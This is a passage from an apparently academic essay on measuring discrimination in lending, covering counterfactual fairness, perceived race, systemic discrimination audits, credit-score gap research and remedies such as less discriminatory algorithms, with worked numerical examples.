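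Their practical advice is more convincing. They want modellers to state, before using a counterfactual, what they take race to be, whom they consulted, why they count certain worlds as similar and what harm the choice might do. Two teams could reach opposite conclusions about Nora with equally careful statistics, and readers could use these statements to see why.

### What the loan officer perceives

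Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, suggest studying the perception of race instead of race itself. An experimenter can't change Nora's race but can change what a loan officer believes it to be. The perception also begins at a specific time. If the officer first learns Nora's race from her name in an email, only what happens after the officer reads her name can be an effect of that perception.

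The date determines which variables a tester should control for. If the officer asks white applicants for proof of overtime but doesn't ask Nora, the income on her file partly reflects how the officer treated her, so the tester should use the income recorded before the email. Controlling for the later figure would cause post-treatment bias.

Critics doubt that studying perceived race instead of race avoids the original difficulty. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people disagree about what race is, so there is no agreed perception of it to manipulate. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues argue that perceiving race is bound up with perceiving names, schools and jobs, citing evidence that a name alone can change how people interpret the rest of an application. In *What is Perceived When Race is Perceived* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann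 observe that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, so a mistake about what these studies measure could wrongly establish or discredit claims in court.

These objections matter less for a test of loan officers than they might seem to. If a name leads an officer to read the whole file less generously, the experiment's result includes that effect, as it should. The bigger limitation is that the approach depends on perception, and some software never receives an applicant's race. Nora's algorithm doesn't, so on this approach race played no part in its refusal, regardless of how her income came to be $40,000.

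### Taking race apart

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose separating race into elements that researchers can study one at a time. A Vox article quoted in Wasow's *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox* (2015) gives skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status as examples. One of Sen and Wasow's designs exposes people to a racial cue, such as a name. The other compares members of the same group who differ in one element that could be changed. A tester might compare Latina applicants who speak to the bank in English with similar applicants who speak to it in Spanish. If those who use Spanish get fewer loans, the bank could hire interpreters, a remedy that would be hard to identify from an overall "effect of race".

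The effects of the separate elements do not always sum to their total effect, though. Suppose an officer refuses Nora only because she has both a Spanish surname and an address in a mostly Latino neighbourhood. Changing either one would get her approved, so adding their effects would count one refusal twice. Kohler-Hausmann also worries that changing one element may alter what the others mean.

Mossé and colleagues offer a more formal reply based on causal abstraction, a way of describing the same system at two levels of detail. In their example, a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object, both because it is crimson and because it is red. Nobody could change the object from red to blue without changing its shade, so shade and colour can't be separate causes in one model. They can appear in two models, linked by a rule that assigns each shade to a colour. The rule works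 if a change of shade has the same effect on the bird as the corresponding change of colour.

In the same way, one model can contain Nora's appearance, ancestry, name and social position, while a simpler one contains only her race. Changing her race means changing enough of those details that the rule now classes her as white. Modularity only has to hold within each model, so race can be a cause even if names and neighbourhoods partly constitute it.

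Many different changes would make Nora white under such a rule, and they may affect the lender differently. If changing her name raised her chance of approval by 1 percentage point and changing her name and address raised it by 9, "the effect of race" would have no single size. In the language-model experiments on mortgage files, stating race outright had more than six times the effect of a name alone. A name is also weaker evidence of race, however, so this difference doesn't prove that the effect is inconsistent. Mossé and colleagues say that whether race works as a cause across different settings is largely an empirical question.

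The tester also has to decide which comparisons matter morally. Perhaps few white women share Nora's address and income. If a bank owes equally risky applicants the same treatment, comparing Nora with one of these women is fair, even if that woman is unusual. But finding no gap between the two would not show that the bank doesn't discriminate, because other comparisons may also matter.

Mossé and colleagues also separate two causal claims that critics and defenders often conflate. Saying that a girl can't watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child" may mean that she could watch it if she were an adult, or that she could watch it if society had different norms about children. Similarly, Nora might have got her mortgage if she had been white, or if being Latina had not carried the disadvantages it does. The second claim expresses much of what the critics mean, and it is still causal. Mossé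 and colleagues can therefore answer the charge that causal talk about race is incoherent, but people still have to choose which details to change in the hypothetical case.

### Adjusting the file before finding a comparison

Alvarez and Ruggieri base their test on changing everything that the protected characteristic has shaped. It extends situation testing, in which a tester compares a complainant with the most similar people in the lender's records. For Nora, a standard test might use the 15 Latino and 15 white applicants with incomes closest to $40,000. The algorithm refuses all 30, so there is no gap in refusal rates between the two groups.

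Counterfactual situation testing uses a causal model to estimate what Nora's file would have been if she were white. If the answer is an income of $60,000, the tester keeps the same 15 Latino applicants but looks for the 15 white applicants closest to $60,000. Suppose six of those fall just short and the algorithm refuses them. The gap in refusal rates is p₁ − p₂ = 100% − 40% = 60 points, where p₁ is the rate in Nora's own group and p₂ the rate in the comparison group. With k people in each group, a lower limit at 95% confidence is

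(p₁ − p₂) − 1.645 · √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/k}

or about 39 points here. Using several neighbours guards against treating one odd decision as a pattern.

Alvarez and Ruggieri tried both tests on invented loan data with 1,712 women. They lowered the women's salaries by an average of $15,000 and reduced their bank balances. The bank approved anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeded $225,000, without using gender.

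| Women with a higher refusal rate in their own group | 15 neighbours per group | 250 neighbours per group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard situation testing | 55 (3.2%) | 204 (11.9%) |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 288 (16.8%) | 534 (31.2%) |

With 15 neighbours, 44 of the 55 cases and 272 of the 288 were statistically significant.

The bank's rule can't treat a man and a woman with identical files differently, so the cases found by the standard test came from imperfect matches near the cut-off. The women's groups in these cases averaged a total of about $224,800 under the bank's formula, compared with about $227,900 for the supposedly similar men. Larger groups include less similar people, which helps to explain why the number of cases rises with the number of neighbours.

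The adjusted test finds more cases because it restores the money that the researchers had taken from the women, but it does not flag everyone. In the paper's main illustration, a woman has a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,048, which rise to $50,796 and $13,852 when the model changes her sex to male. Her total rises from about $70,000 to $120,000, but the bank would refuse her either way.

Alvarez and Ruggieri admit that their test can sound like a self-fulfilling prophecy when group membership is already known to affect finances. They present its findings as initial evidence, which a bank could rebut by showing that it needs to consider income and savings. The results show how many decisions depend on inequalities that the causal model attributes to gender, and are only as reliable as that model. They therefore provide little evidence about whether a bank misjudged anyone.

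### People missing from the records

Fitting such a model to a lender's records is difficult even for someone who has no doubts about race as a cause. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that these models usually assume ignorability:

X(a) ⊥ G for every group a

Here X(a) is the file a person would have as a member of group a, and ⊥ means that X(a) is unrelated to G, the person's actual group. Random assignment makes this true in a trial. In loan records it would mean that if the Latino applicants had been white, their files would look just like those of the actual white applicants.

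That fails when race affects who applies. Suppose 1,000 white people and 1,000 Latino people have the same mix of backgrounds, and being Latino lowers a person's income by $20,000. All the white people apply for mortgages, but the Latino people who earn only $20,000 don't.

| Background | People in each group | Income if white | Income if Latino | Latino members who apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More advantaged | 500 | $60,000 | $40,000 | all |
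| Less advantaged | 500 | $40,000 | $20,000 | none |

Nora earns $40,000, so she comes from the more advantaged half of her group. If she had been white, she would have earned $60,000 and the algorithm would have approved her. But half of the white applicants earn $60,000 and half earn $40,000. A model fitted to the applicants gives the white Nora only a 50% chance of approval, because the records don't show that the less advantaged half of her group did not apply.

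Fawkes and colleagues prove that models of this kind can capture the right counterfactuals only if ignorability still holds among the people in the data. It would hold in a random sample of the population, but loan applicants are rarely a random sample. The researchers also derive a check that can rule such models out, though passing it is no evidence that a model is right. In a widely used dataset drawn from the US census, no such model can be right if any type of woman had more than a 47.5% chance of inclusion. Some types were certain to be included, so the check rules these models out for that dataset. For the German Credit loans the limit is 42.1%, but that figure depends on the dataset's unreliable codes for sex.

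When the assumption fails, a lender whose decisions are counterfactually fair under such a model guarantees only demographic parity among its applicants. Fawkes and colleagues consider whether the calculation might instead describe an applicant whose sex changed at the moment of applying. The tester would then have no reason to alter anything that happened earlier and should hold the file fixed.

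The proofs concern sex, which is close to random at birth. They exclude race because children of different races are born into families that differ in wealth, education and neighbourhood, which makes ignorability implausible even for the whole population.

### Which objections change a lending test

Much of the dispute does not affect an experiment that holds the file fixed. If officers answer fewer emails from Nora than from a white woman with the same finances, the bank has a problem whether we call the cause race, perceived race or a name. Tolbert (2024) argues in *Causal Agnosticism about Race* that the conditions for inferring that race is a cause are often not met, so it is reasonable to withhold judgement. A tester can withhold judgement and still report the difference in replies. The critics give the tester reason to name the exact signal used and to avoid treating one null result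 as proof that race plays no part.

Greiner and Rubin's attention to timing is more directly useful because it can change a regression's result. In Nora's case, it determines whether the tester uses the income the officer recorded or the income she had when she first wrote to the bank.

Estimates that adjust the file are the most vulnerable, because people who disagree about what race is will disagree about what to adjust, and selection can make the estimates wrong even when they agree. Selection is the more serious problem for a lender's own records, because agreeing on what race is would not add the people missing from those records.

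A tester who wants to know why Nora earns $40,000, or why her file is thin, can avoid some of these difficulties by asking about a specific event. The tester could ask what her file would contain if a bank had not refused her parents a mortgage, or if her landlord had reported her rent. Answering these questions doesn't require imagining Nora as white, though it still requires evidence about what would have happened otherwise.

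## Tracing how credit files came to differ

Two women can have the same prospects at 18 and very different credit files at 30. If a lender applies one rule to both files, a test that compares only applicants with the same file will find no discrimination. But if a prejudiced employer or an earlier lender damaged one woman's file, the current lender's rule will lead it to refuse her or charge her more because of that damage. When this happens to many members of a group, the group gets less credit even if no current lender treats its members differently.

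A structural account of a credit gap makes the causal claim that decisions elsewhere changed what lenders see in people's files. It also makes the moral claim that those decisions, or the way they worked together, were unjust. For example, evidence that childhood neighbourhoods affect adult credit scores supports the causal claim, but it doesn't show that anyone acted unjustly in making the neighbourhoods different.

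The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the best-known account of structural injustice in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Young describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. She finds another she can afford, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she doesn't have. Everyone she deals with follows the law and ordinary practice, and nobody wrongs her. Young still considers Sandy's risk of homelessness unjust, because ordinary social processes put many people in her position while widening other people's options.

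Kasirzadeh, who devised the Nora example with Smart, applies Young's account to algorithms in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022), arguing that fairness metrics mostly concern how an algorithm distributes a benefit, such as a mortgage, and so leave out the processes that put people in unequal positions beforehand. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Green distinguishes formal fairness, which concerns a single decision procedure, from substantive fairness, which also includes the social hierarchy around it. Green attributes the conflict between calibration and equal error rates partly to looking only at the procedure. A reformer could also reduce the underlying inequality or make less depend on the decision.

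### Choosing what to hold equal

These philosophical accounts don't tell a tester what to calculate. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, offer a measurable version. They model an economy as a network of decisions, in which what an employer or lender decides about someone can change what a later decision-maker sees. In a 2024 draft, Bohren and colleagues define three quantities:

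- Direct discrimination is treating members of two groups differently when the decision-maker has the same information about them.
- Systemic discrimination is the part of a gap that arises because of direct discrimination in other decisions.
- Total discrimination is the whole gap between equally qualified members of the two groups.

Let a(g, h, q) be the approval rate for members of group g with qualification q when the lender applies the rule it uses for group h. Then

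total = a(A, A, q) − a(B, B, q)

systemic = a(A, A, q) − a(B, A, q)

direct = a(B, A, q) − a(B, B, q)

The systemic and direct parts add up to the total. As with the direct and indirect effects in a causal graph, the split can change if B's rule is the benchmark instead.

The test's result depends on what the tester counts as "equally qualified". Suppose again that 150 of group B's applicants to the two-band lender are in the low band only because an earlier lender overcharged them. Before the overcharging, 700 people in A and 550 in B had strong files.

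| What the tester holds equal | Approved, A | Approved, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present file (high band) | 100% | 100% | none |
| File before the overcharging (strong) | 100% | 72.7% | 27.3 points |
| Actual repayment (would repay) | 77.8% | 50% | 27.8 points |
| Nothing | 70% | 40% | 30 points |

The lender behaves the same way in every row. Its direct discrimination is zero, so the whole gap in each of the last three rows would count as systemic discrimination under the framework, if nothing outside the chosen set of decisions made the groups different.

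If the lender also refused 55 of B's 400 high-band applicants out of prejudice, it would approve 345 of the 550 people with strong earlier files, or 62.7%. Total discrimination among people with strong earlier files would then be 37.3 percentage points, of which 27.3 would be systemic and 10 direct.

The second row supports the most specific accusation, because it starts from a particular date and isolates what one earlier lender did. The other rows are easier to misread. As the comparison of error rates showed, a lender using an imperfect predictor of repayment will usually approve a smaller share of good payers in the riskier group, even if nobody has ever discriminated against them. A comparison that holds nothing equal attributes every difference between the groups to discrimination somewhere. Bohren and colleagues note that this measure can include differences that many people would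 not regard as discriminatory.

The framework also distinguishes harm to applicants' credit records from harm to their ability to repay. If the 150 overcharged applicants would repay a new loan as reliably as the high band, the earlier lender harmed only their records, and the systemic discrimination is "informational". If their old debts have cut their chance of repaying to 60%, it is "technological", because they have become riskier borrowers. In the informational case, a lender that learned to recognise these applicants would make money by approving them. In the technological case, approving them at the high band's price would lose money, so better information wouldn't remove the reason to refuse them.

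### The iterated audit

An ordinary audit compares how one decision-maker treats matched applicants. An iterated audit also measures discrimination in an earlier decision and how much the result of that decision affects later ones.

The main example in the 2024 draft by Bohren and colleagues is a field experiment on hiring at American car-industry firms, using applications that signalled race through names. Among applicants without experience, those with distinctively white names were 13 percentage points more likely to hear back than those with distinctively Black names. The gap was only 4 points among applicants who had held a similar job. But such experience raised an applicant's chances of hearing back by 10 points, and discrimination in the first round made it harder for Black applicants to get it.

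To calculate the size of this effect, the researchers counted local vacancies and asked managers how often a callback led to a job. About half of the total discrimination in the second round was systemic, and an ordinary audit of experienced applicants would have missed that half.

Some information, such as a recommendation letter, is too complex to reduce to one line of experience. In a second experiment, the researchers had a language model write recommendation letters for fictional applicants with male and female names. Hiring managers proposed wages 21% higher for men with letters written for men than for women with letters written for women. When men and women had the same letters, the gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant, so an audit that changed only the names would have found little evidence of discrimination.

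Warning people that the information is biased does not seem to be enough either. In an earlier version of the work, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) told hiring managers how previous discrimination had reduced Black applicants' experience. The managers still favoured the more experienced applicants, and most of the racial gap was systemic. In a laboratory task, participants knew that the reports they saw were biased against a randomly chosen group and could earn more by correcting for this, but those at the last stage made no significant correction. Loan underwriters might do no better if their bank only told them that past discrimination had affected credit files.

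None of these experiments tested lenders, but the method also applies to lending. Suppose a card issuer approves 70% of young applicants from group A and 50% from group B, although their credit files match. Years later, a mortgage lender approves 80% of group A applicants who had a card and 50% of those who didn't. For group B, the rates are 75% and 45%.

The mortgage lender approves 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71% of A. If it applied the same rule to B, it would approve 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%, but it actually approves 60%. The 11-point gap therefore consists of 6 points of systemic discrimination (71 − 65) and 5 points of direct discrimination (65 − 60). The issuer's 20-point gap contributes only 0.2 × 30 = 6 points because a card raises the mortgage approval rate by 30 points, so adding 20 to 5 would greatly overstate the total.

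Such an audit would be harder to run in lending than in hiring. Researchers can invent a CV, but a bank gets its credit reports from a bureau, and a real credit history takes years to build. Most evidence on how credit files came to differ therefore comes from existing records.

### When the scores diverge

The study of 25 million Americans by Bakker and colleagues, which showed that credit scores underpredict default for some groups, also traces how the scores came to differ. The researchers obtained all of one credit bureau's records for people born between 1978 and 1985, and linked as many of these people as they could to their parents and to census and tax data. A second sample covers 1% of people of all ages. The credit records are snapshots taken every four years from 2004 to 2020.

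By age 30, 91% of the people in the census data, and 94% of the Black people, had a credit file. Black 30-year-olds had an average of 10 accounts, compared with 11 for white 30-year-olds, but the two groups' scores differed. Thin files, which matter a good deal among mortgage applicants, therefore can't be the main reason for the gap in the whole population.

| | Average credit score, 2020 | At least 90 days late on a bill or debt in the past four years, at age 30 |
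|---|---|---|
| White | 719 | 36% |
| Black | 621 | 73% |
| Hispanic | 670 | 50% |
| Asian | 746 | 20% |
| Parents in poorest fifth | 630 | 62% |
| Parents in richest fifth | 740 | 20% |

The scores in the last two rows are for people aged 35 to 42. Lenders typically treat a score above 660 as prime. The score gap between Black and white people was 95 points at age 25 and 92 at age 60. Early differences in scores also tended to last. People in the second and fourth fifths of the score distribution in 2008, when they were in their twenties, were 134 points apart that year and 122 points apart twelve years later.

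To find out what drove the gap in credit scores, the researchers reweighted the records of young Black adults to match those of young white adults, one set of characteristics at a time. Having been added to someone else's credit card, often a parent's, accounted for 12% of the gap. The age and type of people's first account added 1%. Missed payments, debts in collection and bankruptcies accounted for another 65%.

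Many of the missed payments were on household bills. More than 36% of Black 30-year-olds had a non-medical bill that a company had passed to a debt collector, most often for a phone, television, electricity or gas. The average amount was about $984. Another 24% had a medical bill in collection, while 15% had fallen behind on a credit card and 10% on a car loan.

This makes it unlikely that discriminatory loan terms started the gap. Phone and electricity companies mostly charge everyone the same prices, and the government sets standard terms for most student loans. Black borrowers did pay 2.3 percentage points more interest on car loans than white borrowers with the same income, according to the study's *Online Appendix*, but that comparison doesn't account for credit scores. Unequal terms may still widen the gap later.

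### How much income and wealth explain

Bakker and colleagues tested the obvious structural explanation for differences in repayment, that some groups have less money. Between 2004 and 2008, the share of white people who avoided a serious delinquency was 37 percentage points higher than the share of Black people who did. Black people's incomes were on average 16 percentile ranks lower, and each rank was associated with a 0.35-point difference in repayment. Multiplying the two suggests that income accounts for about 5.5 points, or 15% of the gap.

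More detailed controls changed little. Comparing people with the same sequence of income deciles over five years, out of 100,000 possible sequences, explained 19% of the gap. Among people who earned more than $300,000 in each of those years, the gap was still 37 points.

Adding wealth explained more of the gaps. In a survey sample of about 7,200 people, income and wealth together explained 33% of the Black–white gap and 45% of the gap by parental income. The share for parental income fell to 33% once the researchers left out people who lived with their parents, because these people's recorded wealth was partly their parents'. The researchers conclude that income and wealth account for at most 10% to 35% of the gaps.

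This is a maximum only if the other things that help people repay tend to go with higher income. That assumption is plausible, and it held for nearly every characteristic the researchers could check. But annual income is a crude measure of whether someone had cash when a bill arrived. A randomised trial by Bartik and colleagues, which the study cites, therefore adds useful evidence. In that trial, payments of $1,000 a month for three years had no significant effect on delinquencies.

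### Growing up in Brooklyn or Indianapolis

Credit scores also vary with where people grew up. Among white people whose parents were at the 25th percentile of income, those from Brooklyn averaged 719 and those from Indianapolis 629. About 33% of the Brooklyn group and 64% of the Indianapolis group had recently fallen at least 90 days behind on a debt.

Families don't choose where to live at random, so this difference might have nothing to do with the places themselves. Bakker and colleagues therefore compared children whose families made similar moves when the children were different ages. Their results fit a simple formula:

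change in chance of repaying = 0.52 × (1 − m/25) × (difference between the two counties)

Here m is the child's age at the move, from 0 to 25, and the last term is the difference in repayment rates between people who stayed in each county. If a family moves to a county where the repayment rate is 10 points higher, a newborn's chance of avoiding serious delinquency as an adult rises by 5.2 points and a ten-year-old's by 3.1, while a 25-year-old's doesn't change. The researchers infer that childhood surroundings cause about half of the variation between counties.

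Two checks support this. When a family moved before a child was born, the timing of the move made no difference. And when siblings moved together, the younger one benefited more, which rules out explanations based on lasting differences between families. The sibling comparison doesn't rule out a change that came with the move, such as a parent's better job, if that also helped younger children more. However, there is independent evidence from Moving to Opportunity, a US government experiment in the 1990s that used a lottery to offer poor families help to move to better-off neighbourhoods. Miller and Soo found that the experiment improved the children's later credit scores.

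Higher adult incomes explained only about a tenth of the effect. Hendren, one of the researchers, told the Minneapolis Fed for *Why do some people pay loans on time* (2026) that adult differences in credit "have their roots in childhood".

The same place can affect groups differently. Among people from families at the 25th percentile of income, the Black-white gap in credit scores was 53 points for those who grew up in Norfolk County, Massachusetts, and 92 points for those who grew up in DuPage County, Illinois. When children moved, their later repayment followed that of their own racial group in the new county (a coefficient of 0.42) much more closely than that of the other group (0.10). If Black and white children grew up in places with smaller racial gaps, the gap between them as adults would probably be smaller too.

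The study's explanation for these differences is much less certain. Controlling for answers to standard questions about inflation, interest and diversification narrowed the racial gap in missed payments only from 18.5 to 17.7 points. Repayment was higher in counties where poorer children had more well-off friends, but that is only a correlation.

The researchers tentatively suggest that children pick up local ways of handling money. Adults who grew up where many people fell behind on car loans, as in North Texas, were more likely to fall behind on car loans in particular. The researchers stress that they do not mean innate differences between groups, and that such habits may be adaptations to scarce money or to the lenders nearby.

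### Two answers about bias

The study's two tests suggest opposite biases in credit scores, the first in favor of Black people and the second against them. Black people have a higher delinquency rate than white people with the same score, and adjusting scores to reflect this would widen the average gap between the two groups from 100 points to about 130. The second test, in the *Online Appendix*, compares people with the same outcome. Among those with no serious delinquency from 2016 to 2020, Black people had started with an average score 75 points below white people's average of 735. Among those with a serious delinquency, the starting gap was 39 points.

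In Bohren and colleagues' terms, the 75 points are total discrimination, with later repayment as the qualification. None of it is direct discrimination, because the score does not use race. Some of it may not be systemic discrimination either, since imperfect prediction alone could account for part of it. However the 75 points are classified, a Black borrower who paid on time was likely to have faced worse credit terms than a white borrower who did the same.

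### Evidence from further back

Neither bias test shows whether past injustice caused the missed payments, and the comparison of counties doesn't explain how the counties came to differ. Researchers have turned to history, particularly redlining, to investigate both questions.

In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, graded city neighbourhoods for lending risk and coloured the lowest grade red. In *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021) compared areas on either side of the boundaries and found that lower grades reduced home ownership and house values, and increased segregation, for decades.

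Historians disagree about how much effect the maps themselves had. Fishback and colleagues, in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, found that the agency lent widely to Black homeowners. The Federal Housing Administration, a separate body, refused to insure mortgages in most Black urban neighbourhoods, and had begun doing so before the maps existed. This evidence bears more on which institution is to blame than on whether there was lasting harm.

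House values matter because a home is many families' main asset. But the effect of redlining on today's credit scores is probably indirect. Multiplying the studies' estimates together would not give its size, because the redlining studies concern neighbourhoods and the credit study found that wealth explains only part of the gap in repayment.

Access to banks links past and present more directly. Bakker and colleagues cite research by Brown, Cookson and Heimer, who found that people who grew up on Native American reservations with more exposure to financial institutions had fewer delinquencies as adults. They also cite work on the Freedman's Savings Bank, which served formerly enslaved people. According to that work, the bank's collapse in 1874 affected financial behaviour for generations. A structural account needs this kind of link between an identifiable failure and later habits. But this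 link concerns one event, and the evidence doesn't establish how much of the present racial gap such events explain.

### Whether a lender can answer for history

The two-band lender never overcharged anyone. It might reasonably object that it shouldn't be held responsible for what another lender did to 150 of its applicants, especially since its records may not identify those 150 among the 600 people in B's low band. If it approved all 600 at its usual price, 240 would default.

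Young accepts much of this. She reserves blame for people who have done something wrong. But she argues that everyone whose ordinary conduct helps sustain an unjust process shares a different kind of responsibility, which is to join others in changing it, and that those with more power over the process should do more.

Lenders do have some power, because a bank that reports a missed payment, or doesn't report a credit limit, changes how other lenders see the customer. But many early delinquencies involve phone, electricity and medical bills, so the companies that send those bills to debt collectors may have more influence than any bank. Young's argument gives lenders a reason to help reform the system. It doesn't establish how much any one of them is obliged to do, and it would be a mistake to report a systemic gap as discrimination by the lender being tested.

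A sceptic could also say that "structure" explains too much. If direct discrimination is absent, the tester blames earlier discrimination, and if income doesn't explain the gap, the tester turns to wealth, then neighbourhood, then culture. This objection is fair against anyone who treats the whole raw gap as proof of injustice.

The objection that structural explanations cannot be tested is less fair to an account that identifies an earlier decision and how it affected the credit file, because evidence can count against such an account. Low income was a natural structural explanation for missed payments, but it explained less than a fifth of the Black–white gap. Local differences in how lenders treat adults were also a poor explanation for the variation between counties, since moving after the age of 25 had no effect. The explanation based on childhood surroundings passed a test that could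 have disproved it. The suggestion about local habits has passed fewer tests, and a defender of it would still have to show that an injustice produced the habits.

The most influential objection in practice is that unequal repayment is a real risk, whatever its cause. A bank loses the same amount on a default whether the borrower was unlucky, careless or the victim of an earlier injustice. Bakker and colleagues regard differences in access to credit as consistent with lenders responding rationally to differences in delinquency.

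A structural account can accept that the risk is real. Its quarrel is with the idea that a real risk must be a fixed fact about the borrower, or that she should bear the whole cost of it. The *Online Appendix* includes a model lender that pays 5% for its money and recovers half of what delinquent borrowers owe. If borrowers have a 50% chance of delinquency, it has to charge 40% interest to break even:

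1.05 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.40

A borrower who pays 40% interest is surely more likely to fall behind than she would be at 10%. The model leaves this out by assuming that the new loan is too small to affect her chance of repaying. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that credit scores may affect repayment, and leave the question to future research. The effect is unlikely to explain the first missed phone bill, but it could help explain why a low score at age 25 is so hard to raise.

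The score also measures a somewhat different risk from the one a particular lender takes. The study counts anyone who falls 90 days behind on any account, but people who miss a credit card payment may still pay their mortgage. A mortgage lender that defends a refusal as a response to real risk therefore needs evidence about mortgages. If that evidence supports the refusal, the structural account doesn't make the loan any safer, but it gives others a reason to ask why the applicant's first unpaid bills were so likely and whether they should count against her for so long.

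## Choosing a remedy and predicting its effects

A lender that finds discrimination, or a gap it wants to narrow, can choose among several remedies. Each suits a different diagnosis.

| What testing found | Remedy that fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An input reveals group but barely predicts repayment | Remove the input or cancel its proxy effect | Other inputs take its place |
| Another model could predict about as well with a smaller gap | Switch to the less discriminatory alternative | The smaller gap may be luck |
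| One group has thin files | Gather better data | The new data may contain proxies |
| Staff treat similar applicants differently | Automate the step | Software may keep or widen other gaps |
| The same score means different risks in different groups | Set a cut-off for each group | US law mostly forbids it |
| Past exclusion left a group with less wealth or worse records | Lend under a programme for underserved groups | Borrowers who default may end up worse off |

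Training loan officers to treat everyone alike would not reduce the two-band lender's gap, because that lender already applies one rule to everybody. Replacing a bank's scoring model would probably not stop an employee from helping only white applicants with their paperwork.

### Removing proxies and filling in thin files

Deleting a proxy can also delete useful information. Suppose people in one district default more often than people elsewhere, perhaps because jobs are scarce there, and members of group B default more often than members of group A wherever they live.

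| Default rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In the district | 14% | 24% |
| Elsewhere | 10% | 20% |

Four-fifths of the applicants from the district belong to B, compared with one-fifth of those from elsewhere. A model that uses addresses but not group membership will predict a default rate of 22% in the district and 12% elsewhere. Living in the district accounts for only 4 of those 10 percentage points. The other 6 come from the larger share of B among the district's applicants, and the model adds them to the predicted risk of every applicant who lives there, including members of A.

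*Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (Lam, 2024) proposes a way to keep the 4 points and remove the 6. The lender trains its model with race as an input, which lets the model estimate the district's effect separately. The lender then scores every applicant as if they were white. If A is the white group, everyone in the district gets a predicted default rate of 14% and everyone else gets 10%.

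The method needs members of both groups at each value of an input. So few white people attend historically Black colleges, for example, that a model can't separate the effect of the college from the effect of race. The method can also make a score less accurate for one group. In the example, B's default rate would be 10 points higher than the lender expected. Coots and colleagues showed that using race in the score can correct such errors, but Lam's method avoids using race that way.

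Better data is the natural remedy for thin files, but its effect on approvals depends on the lender's cut-off. In the earlier thin-file example, better data let the lender approve 500 of group B's 1,000 members instead of none. At the more lenient lender, with a cut-off of 70%, the same improvement would have hurt B by reducing approvals from 1,000 to 500, because the lender could tell more of its members apart.

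The choice of data also matters. Rent, utility bills and bank transactions are obviously connected to paying debts. Lam also cites research linking default to anonymous email addresses and to words such as "please" and "promise" in a loan application. A lender that used these signals might mostly be measuring how different groups write.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is a different model or policy that serves the lender's purpose about as well but with a smaller gap between groups. Such alternatives often exist because models with equal overall accuracy can rank individual applicants differently.

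Suppose the two-band lender can afford 100 more loans. One model would give them to low-band applicants from group A with long careers and large card balances, while a second would give them to low-band applicants from group B with short careers and small balances. If 60% of the applicants each model selected would repay, the lender would do equally well with both. But the adverse impact ratio would be 0.50 (400/800) with the first model and 0.71 (500/700) with the second.

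The simplest search drops one input at a time. The lender removes an input, retrains the model, and measures its accuracy and gap on applicants it did not use for training. It then restores that input and removes the next. A wider search also varies the combination of inputs, the settings that govern training, and the random numbers used in it. This can produce thousands of candidates. The lender discards those that predict much worse than the original and chooses the one with the smallest gap from the rest. An invented search might look like this:

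| Candidate | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.750 | 0.70 |
| Original without postcode | 0.749 | 0.73 |
| Original without time in current job | 0.740 | 0.78 |
| Best of 2,000 varied models | 0.745 | 0.81 |

A lender that accepts no loss of accuracy will keep the original model. One that considers only dropping a single input will remove postcode if it tolerates a 1% fall in AUC, or time in current job if it tolerates 2%. The wider search does better than either removal while keeping the fall within 1%. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), courts and regulators have asked for alternatives that are "equally effective" or "approximately equally effective". These two standards could lead to different choices here.

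A numerical standard would not be enough on its own. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show this in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* with a deliberately absurd model that approves everyone in the lender's old data who repaid, no one in it who defaulted, and everyone who has applied since. Nobody yet knows whether the recent applicants will repay, so a court would have to measure accuracy on the old data, but it could measure the gap in approval rates between groups on the new data. The model would score perfectly on both measures, but it would be useless to the lender because it approves every new applicant.

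Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by its expected performance on future applicants. A lender must be able to reasonably expect the alternative to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap. A table of results is not enough to judge this, because a very complicated alternative may only fit the peculiarities of past data.

### Limits on what a search can find

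Lenders may argue that a gap is unavoidable when groups repay at different rates. Laufer and colleagues worked out when this is true. They measure a policy's usefulness as U = t − λf, where t and f are again the approval rates among people who would repay and people who would default, and λ is the weight given to f. If group A has the higher repayment rate, some policy with no gap is at least as useful as the lender's whenever the lender's U is no higher than

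U* = 1 − min(n_A/n₊, λn_B/n₋) · (p_A − p_B)

Here n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the total numbers who would repay and default, and p_A and p_B are the groups' repayment rates. With λ = 1, the two-band lender has U* = 1 − 0.654 × 0.09 = 0.94. Its U is 0.65 − 0.23, or about 0.41, which is far below the level at which a gap becomes mathematically necessary.

But no real lender could follow the policy behind that 0.94. That policy approves only people who would repay, and refuses 90 of A's 810 good payers so that each group gets 720 loans. The two-band lender can't tell which applicants within a band would repay. The theorem shows that different repayment rates alone don't make a gap unavoidable, but Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show a lender could find a gap-free model with the data it has.

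Finding the least discriminatory model can also take too long. Laufer and colleagues prove that the search is NP-hard even for a lender with complete information about its applicants, so no known method is fast in every large case. The task resembles choosing numbers from a long list that add up exactly to a given total. However, a lender with the same information could efficiently find a model whose gap is very close to the smallest possible, so the difficulty of the exact search is a poor reason to keep a model with a large, avoidable gap.

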